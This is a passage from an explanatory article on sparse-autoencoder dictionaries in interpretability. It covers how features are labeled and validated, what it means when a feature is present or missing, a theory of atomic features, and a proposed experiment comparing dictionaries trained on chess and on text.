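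Some features were closely associated with whether an attempt succeeded. Of the 30 attempts that activated feature 480 most strongly, 29 failed, often with the arm almost still near its target. To name such features, the researchers had a vision-language model describe video clips in which a feature's activation rose. They tested whether the descriptions could identify further clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when they shuffled the descriptions among features.

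Some odd cases don't show up in the averages. The precise-sounding description "open gripper approaching the not-yet-grasped middle moka pot" had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while shuffled descriptions reached 0.95 on the same feature. Another description scored 0.89, but shuffled ones scored 0.85, so its high score is weak evidence that it suits that feature in particular.

Rogers and colleagues worked in a simulator, which has to track the arm and the objects. A program could use this tracking data to check a claim such as "the gripper is near the pot", which would partly substitute for a game board. A claim such as "the robot is hesitating" would be harder to check, and a robot in a real kitchen would have no such data.

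### What a feature's presence or absence shows

Finding a feature and failing to find one are not equally informative. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents some concept. If the model does represent the concept, the dictionary has a feature for it half the time. If the model doesn't, a misleading feature passes the researcher's tests 2% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the first row below. Each of the other rows changes one assumption, and all the inputs are invented for illustration.

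| Assumptions | Chance the model represents the concept if a feature passes | Chance if none does |
|---|---|---|
| Common concept, strict tests | 96% | 34% |
| Rare concept, found 10% of the time | 83% | 48% |
| Common concept, lax tests that pass 30% of misleading features | 63% | 42% |

Finding no feature for a rare concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. This would apply, for example, to a model audit that finds no feature for deception.

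The reliability of a positive finding depends on the tests. The ChessGPT features for check lost their perfect scores when the "+" sign that marks check was deleted, so a good test should change the input's form while keeping its meaning. Features from a random network should also fail the test. A feature that passes is good evidence that the information is present, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

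Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a reason why dictionaries miss rare concepts. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, a feature may be missing only because its concept is too rare for a dictionary of that size.

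They tested the theory on two models that turn a whole text into a single vector. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features. This is encouraging for positive findings, since a feature that recurs across dictionaries is less likely to be an accident of training. But Chanin cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred when they retrained the same SAE from another random starting point.

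Stable features could also be wrong, because every dictionary might merge the same common combinations. The theory rules out equally efficient alternative dictionaries only if features occur in every combination and at varied strengths. Board features don't meet this condition, since a disc can't be both mine and theirs. Dictionaries of pairs, like the one in the two-square example, could therefore be equally efficient, so the low coverage in games doesn't refute the theory.

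### Searching for unknown concepts

Missing features are weak evidence, which matters for a popular defense of dictionaries. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that most negative results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as detecting it in text or steering a model toward it. Probes and prompts are often better for these tasks. *Position* recommends dictionaries for finding concepts the researcher could not have specified beforehand.

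One of their examples is a search for what makes people click on news headlines. Researchers train an SAE on vectors that represent the headlines, select the features that best predict clicks, and have a language model describe each one. If a description is "asks a how-to question", for example, they can label the headlines for that concept directly and test whether it predicts clicks. They no longer need the feature for this test, so it doesn't matter much if the feature missed some headlines that fit the description.

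This is a good way to deal with unreliable features. It also fits the study of Claude's line-breaking, where dictionary features helped researchers find better quantities to probe for. A dictionary is useful if it helps researchers find the right concept, even if a probe then detects that concept better.

But the later tests can only catch false leads, and can't reveal a concept that the dictionary never suggested. This is acceptable in a search for hypotheses, where one good discovery can justify the work. Peng and colleagues also list safety auditing as a use, and there the limitation is serious if the aim is to show that a model has no dangerous behavior. They acknowledge that some researchers consider acting on known concepts the more important problem.

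Experimenters could test this proposal directly in games. They could give researchers who had never seen the list of chess properties a fixed time to study either a dictionary or the network's neurons, then count how many properties each group discovered. They should also record useful discoveries that aren't on the list, because Zhang's undescribed features suggest that a list can be incomplete even for Othello.

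### A fair head-to-head experiment

A direct comparison should separate two differences that existing studies mix together, the difference between games and text and the difference between exact and vague concepts. Chess has vague concepts as well, and text has some exact ones:

| | Chess | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, labeled by a program | A knight is on f3 | A bracket is still open |
| Vague, labeled by several people | The king is unsafe | The writer is being sarcastic |

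Researchers could train two transformers of the same size, one on chess records and one on text, and then train the same types of SAE on both, with the same number of features and the same amount of data. Several training runs of each would show how much of any difference is noise. Researchers could also vary the layer, the sparsity and the scaling of the activations, since a given setting may suit one network better than the other.

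Each chess concept should also be matched with a text concept that is about as common and that a linear probe detects about as well. Otherwise a low score could mean that the network never learned the concept. For the vague concepts, labelers should agree with one another about as often on chess as on text, because no feature can match inconsistent labels perfectly.

To measure what the dictionaries miss, the researchers would compare, for each concept, the best single feature and a pooled group of features with a probe, a trivial classifier and a dictionary from a random network. They should choose the features and the pooling method on one set of inputs and score them on another.

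Researchers would also need to sample features at random from each dictionary, because a list of concepts can't show how many features are understandable. The same people or language models would label the features in both dictionaries, using examples from the full range of activations, and then predict when each feature fires on new inputs. These raters should first show that they understand game positions and text equally well.

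If chess scored higher in both rows of the table, that would be evidence that something about games makes features clearer. If exact concepts scored higher than vague ones in both columns, the advantage would come from exactness, and dictionaries should work about as well on the exact parts of language as they do in games. If the differences disappeared once the concepts were equally common and equally easy for a probe to read, the apparent advantage of games would mostly reflect researchers' choice of concepts to test.
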